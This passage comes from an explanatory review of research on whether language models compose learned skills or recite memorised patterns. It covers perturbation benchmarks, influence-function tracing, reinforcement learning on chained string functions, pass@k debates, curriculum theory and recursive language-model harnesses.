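A small change to a task's rules should lower a model's accuracy more if the model has memorised the task in its usual form than if it has learned the task's parts. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) describes tests based on this idea. In one, the model has to decide whether a chess opening is legal after the knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. In ordinary chess, White can open with a pawn move and then move the bishop from f1 to e2. In the variant, that second move is illegal because the piece on f1 is a knight, which cannot move one square diagonally. The language models of 2023 had some success on such variants but did clearly worse than on the usual versions.

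The models might have done worse on the chess variant, in which bishops and knights swap starting squares, because they had misread the new rule. To check whether they had understood the change, the researchers also asked them where the bishops start. Even a model that passes this check may find the variant harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. A strong chess player would also make more mistakes after such a swap, because practice makes the usual moves quicker and more reliable. A drop in accuracy shows that performance depends on familiarity, and any remaining success shows that part of the skill carries over.

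*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied the idea to school maths by turning questions from a popular benchmark into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the question included a remark that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a question might read, "A baker makes 30 rolls and sells 18. Seven of the rolls are a little darker than the rest. How many are left?" The answer is 12, but a model that subtracts every number in the question will get 5.

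There are two objections to the results with new numbers. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, as when 7 × 8 becomes 17 × 38. Scores also vary by chance, and a model that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 84 and 96 on a new set of 100 questions. Neither objection explains a large drop after an irrelevant remark, but the remark also makes the question longer and adds a number, which may account for some of the drop.

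*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes controls for the extra number and the added length. For each misleading remark, the researchers wrote a harmless one with the same number, such as "The bakery is at 7 Mill Lane" in a problem about a baker. If the misleading remark lowers accuracy more than the harmless one, the cause must be how the model interprets the remark. Added length alone changed accuracy by only less than two percentage points. A model misled by the remark has chosen the wrong operations, though it may carry out each one correctly.

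Detkov and colleagues compared real and invented names. For chains of six facts, the models scored 4 to 29% when the prompt used invented names and 36 to 71% when it used the real ones. From memory alone, they scored 2 to 6%. The chains were equally long in each case, so most of the improvement with real names probably comes from familiarity with the people and places. The 16 distracting chains also changed from invented to real names, which may have made them easier to tell apart. With up to three facts, the models scored at least 94% on invented names, so they did not need familiar names for short chains.

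### Tracing answers back to training documents

Developers with access to the training text can investigate which documents affected an answer. Ruis and colleagues did this for two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had counted for more in training.

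For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and the model drew on different documents for different questions. For simple maths questions, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents seldom contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence the model's answers to many questions of one type, and they often explained a method or contained code for it.

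This is good evidence against example memorisation, but the researchers searched a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what such models train on, so documents with the answers could lie outside it. The result is much weaker evidence of composition, because a model could handle new slopes with either a learned method or a task-specific mapping. To tell these apart, researchers would have to trace answers to problems that combine two methods and check whether the influential documents explain each method separately.

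Another option is to train a model from scratch on known text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes models that learned facts about 100,000 people. For a held-out group, the best model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. But even when a model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, it always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend. Because the researchers knew the training data, they could attribute the failure to missing combinations rather than missing facts.

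*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure after pretraining on a public collection of general text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three others were born in the same years, and asked for a year that the model could find only by combining two of these statements. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training. Some of the largest reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also included 500 tokens of other text. The much larger models in Detkov and colleagues' study had no trouble combining two facts in the prompt, so this ability seems to require larger models and more training.

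### Different kinds of novelty and failure

A single score for "new" problems can mix several abilities. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests three of them separately, using programs that generate maths problems. Some problems are harder versions of a practised type, some combine two skills practised separately, and some need a different approach because the practised method works badly. After fine-tuning on the practice problems, Qwen models improved notably on the harder versions, only a little on the combinations, and hardly at all on the problems that needed a different approach.

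The researchers controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data, so success on the combinations could have come from examples seen in pretraining. The limited improvement is easier to interpret. It is also a reason not to treat longer problems as a substitute for new combinations, since the same training can help with one and barely affect the other.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested six models on 354 maths problems to distinguish kinds of failure. A separate model broke each problem into intermediate steps, and the researchers tested the six models on every step by itself. They then gave each model the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and all their answers. In 33 to 48% of cases, a model could solve every tested step alone but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to all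 the steps. The range fell to 24 to 37% after the researchers removed problems with likely grading errors.

These shares describe a deliberately difficult set, because the researchers had selected problems that one small model failed as a whole even though it succeeded at each step. Their "composition gap" also includes failures at the final step itself. They left that step out of the separate tests because its answer is essentially the answer to the problem. A model that cannot do the final step would therefore be counted in the same category as one that can do every step but does not put them together.

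A small trial with only ten programming problems had a different outcome. The models succeeded in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41.2% with a list of steps, and 88.8% with working code for each step. In this trial, the models could usually combine parts they were given, and much of their difficulty was in finding the right ones.

### New proofs

The strongest evidence that AI systems can compose comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for years. One was the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. It implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the start-up Physical Superintelligence found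 the proof on the third day of a run, using a system built around an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has passed Lean, a program that checks every inference, and that human experts have worked through it.

No training set can have contained this proof, so contamination cannot explain it. The proof is also a demanding kind of composition, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Arranging familiar pieces into a valid whole that nobody had produced before is compositional generalisation, even if every short passage of the proof resembles something in the literature, as Dziri and colleagues' account of matched pieces would suggest. The claim that systems built on language models can only repeat combinations from their training data is therefore false.

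The proof is much weaker evidence of reliability. A system that finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000 independent attempts, and an automatic checker can pick that one out. Liu and colleagues found a milder effect with their pairs of maths problems, where average success rose from 8.2% with one attempt to 33.3% when a success in any of up to 128 attempts counted. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe current models as able to solve superhuman tasks but still unreliable at combining familiar skills. Both can be true, because a model may succeed when it has many attempts and a checker, but most users need a correct answer on the first try and have no checker.

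The proof also doesn't show how the system found it, and outsiders can't tell how much of its success came from the model's weights and how much from the search and checking around it. The system could write down intermediate results and return to them, whereas the models in most of the two-fact tests had to answer at once, so its success is no reason to expect a small gap on those tests.

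## Intermediate steps, reinforcement learning and external programs

Even a very small network combines parts more reliably when it can write down intermediate results, and the six letter maps help explain why.

### Why written steps help

For the task 3-1-6-3, a direct model has to compute x from c in one pass through its layers. A step-by-step model writes k, then t, then b, then x. After each letter, the network runs again with that letter added to its input. It therefore gets one pass per function, so its fixed number of layers no longer has to compute the whole chain in a single pass.

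The network also faces a familiar problem in each pass. It finds the next function in the instruction and applies it to the last letter it wrote, which requires only the six primitive tables. The tables stay the same however long the sequence is, but the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with its length, as *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out. Written steps in the training data also show the tables directly.

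Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models were near-perfect on new sequences of a familiar length but did worse when functions appeared in unfamiliar positions, because the network still has to learn which function comes next.

Errors also accumulate over long chains, as they do in long multiplication. If each of T steps is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the whole chain is right with probability p^T. Applying one function to a six-letter string takes six lookups, so if each lookup is 99.9% accurate, p = 0.999⁶, or about 99.4%. The final string is then right 97.6% of the time after four functions, 89% after 20 and 55% after 100. To be right 90% of the time after 100 functions, the network would need about 99.98% accuracy per lookup.

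Errors on the letter maps are close to permanent because a one-to-one map never turns two different letters into the same one. Other functions can remove errors. Filtering out consonants, for example, also removes a wrong consonant. A model that checks its work can do better than p^T, and a model whose later steps are harder will do worse.

### Rewarding correct answers to combined problems

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this can teach a language model to combine skills it already has.

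They wrote 25 functions on strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages:

1. The model solved problems with one function while the function's definition was in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model therefore had to learn what each name stood for.
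2. With the definitions hidden, the researchers trained the model further on functions from one group and tested it on compositions of functions from another.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
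| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the last row was never trained on combinations of the functions in the test, so it cannot have learned a separate mapping for each pair. It also solved about 15% of problems with four functions.

The test contains some composition equivalence. Three pairs of functions do the same thing under different names, and two functions (reversing the order of words and deleting everything except letters) leave a single word unchanged. But the test was the same for all the models, so this is unlikely to explain the large differences between them.

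The kinds of error also changed. On three-function problems, the other models ignored the composition in more than half of their answers, for instance by applying only one function. The model in the last row never did this. In 55% of its answers, it followed the structure correctly but made a mistake in an individual function.

Accumulated error alone would not produce such a steep decline. An accuracy of 64% on two functions corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three. Some functions, such as one that doubles every letter, lengthen the string, which may make later steps harder.

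Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning was essential, but they compared it with a narrow form of supervised training. Their fine-tuned model learned only from its own successful attempts, and it began with few successes on composed problems. Pruthi and colleagues trained step-by-step models on correct intermediate strings, without reinforcement learning, and these models combined letter maps almost perfectly. So supervised training can teach composition if the worked steps are good enough.

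The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including two-function problems raised it to 35%. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

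The small gain from training on single functions suggests that reinforcement learning in general was not the cause. But in Countdown the model must search for the right operations, which the string problems specify. The model may therefore have carried over a habit of working through several steps, which is broader than applying one function to the output of another.

### Practising parts and practising wholes

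He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same difference between practising parts and practising combinations. Their tasks involved data structures such as lists and trees. A single-operation task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of a list. A combined task might be to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1. Counting positions from 0, the combined task turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 5, 4, 3].

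Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did not reliably help with combined tasks, while training on combined tasks helped with both. The two groups had the same number of training steps, although a combined problem gives practice in several operations at once. This extra practice is probably not the main reason the second group did better on combined tasks, because both groups did about equally well on single operations.

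The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. All the models were nearly perfect on the separate operations, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those soon fell to almost zero on the combined task as problems grew. The model trained on combined tasks did much better but also declined sharply with length. In a simple chain, the model needs only the latest result, but at a merge it also has to find the right results from much earlier in its written work.

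He and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on worked solutions generated by a program. It did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, where reinforcement learning did better. Training on correct worked steps may therefore be enough for a model to solve new combinations of a familiar length, but not longer chains.

Two studies of mathematics fit this pattern. After reinforcement learning, the models in *OMEGA* often scored above 69% on the separate skills but improved only a little on combined problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of maths problems in which the second problem used the answer to the first. A 4-billion-weight model trained this way solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The study did not control what its models had seen in pretraining,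 so the result is weaker evidence of a new ability than the string experiment.

The structure of a combination affects its difficulty, as does its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented Countdown solutions as trees. Models learned balanced trees, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deep, lopsided ones. Trees with most of their operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), remained difficult even when compared with trees of equal depth. The models also solved problems whose tree shapes were missing from training, which is better evidence of composition than success on longer problems alone.

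### Does training only sharpen existing abilities?

A model may look as though it has learned something new when it has only become more consistent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

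1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with many. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the lead. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems from another benchmark and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They conclude that this kind of training makes good solutions more likely without adding new ones, whereas training on a stronger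 model's solutions can add new ones.

Yuan and colleagues reply that training puts little pressure on a model to learn a new skill if it can already solve the training problems some of the time. On their easy string problems, the gap between the trained and original models shrank with more attempts, but on five-function problems it grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports similar gains for a transformer whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that it had rarely solved before, even with far more attempts.

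Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) present a more direct challenge in *Select and Improve*. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic modulo 11, using arbitrary symbols for the numbers. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each problem depended on the previous answer. The model improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not at all if it had included only separate problems, even though the model could solve those.

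The length of the chains at the start of reinforcement learning may explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues started with chains of two, which their model could sometimes solve, so training had some successful compositions to reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three to five. A model that cannot yet chain problems will guess the right answer about once in 11 attempts, and training then rewards an answer reached without composition. Reinforcement learning on chains of two would test this explanation.

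Other work suggests that a model needs some way to reach its first successes. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, which uses the same kind of string task, concludes that supervised examples supply material that reinforcement learning separates into reusable parts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gave models a teacher's help on problems near the limit of their ability before reinforcement learning, and both pass@1 and pass@256 improved. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the new ways of solving problems could have come from the teacher.

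### Building long solutions from short ones

Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, calculate how much a learner can save by starting with short problems. They study chains in which the same rule π applies at every step:

sₜ = π(sₜ₋₁, wₜ).

For the letter maps, sₜ₋₁ is the current string, wₜ is the next function and sₜ is the new string.

Their main assumption is about coverage, or how often a model already produces a correct solution. From any starting state, the model must solve a block of B steps correctly with probability at least 1/C. It can be quite unreliable, as long as it produces a correct short solution within a reasonable number of attempts.

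Suppose C is 4, each block has five steps (B = 5) and the full task has 50 (T = 50). The probability of solving all ten blocks in one attempt could be as low as (1/4)¹⁰, or about one success per million attempts. In general, the expected number of attempts can grow as C^(T/B). If the model instead repeats each block until a checker accepts the result, then starts the next block from there, it needs at most four attempts per block on average, or 40 in total.

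The learner then trains on the separate blocks and chains the resulting short-range model. It has to be very accurate on each block, because errors add up. If each of ten blocks has an error rate of 2.5%, the whole chain can be wrong up to 25% of the time, even if the errors are not independent. To reach the required accuracy, the method trains several models, each concentrating on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong, and lets them vote. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total number of checks is at most about

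d/ε + (T/B + 1) · d · C,

where ε is the final error rate and d measures the variety of rules that the learner might have to consider. The number of blocks now multiplies the cost instead of appearing in the exponent.

The theory's most demanding condition is a checker that can judge the result after any block. Ordinary maths problems come with a final answer but often have no answer key for the steps. The theory also requires the current state to contain everything needed for the next step, which excludes tasks that reuse much earlier results unless the state stores them all. The rule is the same at every step, so the difficulty with unfamiliar positions cannot arise.

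Rajaraman and colleagues also analyse a learner that can ask for the correct state at any step it chooses. The number of requests it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of T. Learning from complete written solutions, or from final answers alone, can require a number of examples proportional to T.

In experiments without a checker, a weak starting model can undermine this approach. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to find routes through one room, then joined the predicted routes to make training examples with more rooms. A starting model with 99.4% accuracy on one room eventually averaged 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. If a model solved each room independently with its starting accuracy p, its accuracy on T rooms would be p^T, which gives averages of about 96% and 25% for these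 two models. Even the better model therefore did worse than accumulated one-room errors would predict.

The rule for joining answers can also be wrong. Adding numbers in two-digit blocks works for 1133 + 2244, since 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 3377. It fails for 1160 + 2245, because 60 + 45 = 105 carries into the next block, and the rule gives 33105 instead of 3405. Removing such examples from the training data restored progress. In another task, filtering removed the wrong answers but left some kinds of answer without any training examples, and the network failed on those.

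Despite these problems, Shin and colleagues found that briefly training a model on combined answers can help reinforcement learning get started when the model's own attempts rarely succeed. This fits the explanation above for why some models in *Select and Improve* failed to improve.

### Programs that divide a long task

A harness is a program that decides what text a language model receives and runs the model's tools. Many harnesses add each action and result to one record, which the model reads before every new action. On a long task, this record eventually becomes unlike anything in the model's training data.

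In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang and colleagues study recursive language models, which store a long input outside the model. The model writes code that inspects parts of the input, sends short pieces to further copies of the model and combines their answers. To process a huge collection of short texts, for instance, the code can obtain a label for each batch and then count the labels. The full task may be new, but each call looks like something the model can already do, a property the researchers call "locally in-distribution".

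They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on short tasks, with and without a recursive harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. At the extreme, inputs grew from 32,000–64,000 tokens to 2–4 million. Without the harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but generalised poorly to the long ones. With the harness, results on long tasks stayed close to those on short tasks. Anyone who compared only the training scores would often have chosen the system that generalised worse.

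Some strategies also transferred between subjects. Training the system to find texts with a similar writing style, for example, helped it find similar maths problems. Simpler harnesses that ran code without calling further copies of the model did well when code could solve the whole task, but poorly when many small parts of the task required judgement about meaning.

Transfer was weaker when the tasks had less in common. Training on the short tasks raised Qwen3-30B's average on eight harder benchmarks by 7 points, but raised the average of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, by only 2.4. RLM-27B, a version of the stronger model, gained 12.4 points after fine-tuning on artificial tasks. However, another AI model had designed those tasks around strategies suited to the benchmarks, so this gain is weaker evidence that the system can find a new way to divide a problem.

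Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could solve several tasks in a row. They chose 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in chains of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If errors were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains, and more with the second attempt that the test allowed. It completed 55.2%. Selecting tasks on which the model had done well somewhat inflated the 97.5% figure, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

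Further training taught the model to hand the remaining tasks to a new copy of the whole system, which started with a fresh record, and success rose to 77.5%. Giving the model a hint to do this, without the training, lowered success to 47.2%.

### Does the network compose, or does the program?

Suppose a program reads the instruction 3-1-6-3, runs a network to apply function 3 to c, runs it again to apply function 1 to the output, and so on. Even a network that scores 0% on held-out sequences by itself could solve almost all 1,296 tasks this way, provided it had learned to apply each function separately. The score would be good evidence that the network had learned the six functions, but a programmer would have supplied the ability to chain them.

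The recursive harness is a less clear case because the model writes the code for each task. The model has to work out how to divide the problem, and the transfer between subjects is evidence that it can reuse a plan. The computer stores the intermediate results and repeats the plan as often as necessary. A model can therefore succeed on an input 64 times longer even if it couldn't keep track of the longer chain itself.

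Ordinary written reasoning also relies on a program, a simple loop that feeds each new symbol back into the network. But the network determines every step itself and has to find the relevant parts of a growing text. Written reasoning therefore tests the network harder than running it in a harness that selects the relevant text for each call.

With the same weights, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5% on the eight benchmarks by itself and 46.1% in the recursive harness. Part of the improvement came from access to inputs far too long for the model to read directly. However, Qwen3-30B fell from 22.6% to 15.3% in the same harness before training, so the ability did not come from the program alone. The 46.1% score is the relevant one for someone who will use Qwen3.8-27B with that harness, but it does not predict what the model can do alone.

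Such a score would also not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never doubted that a conventional program could combine parts systematically. To measure the model's own contribution, researchers could give it correct answers to all its smaller calls, as Zhang and colleagues did in some of their training tasks. Any remaining failures would come from how the model divided the problem or combined the answers.
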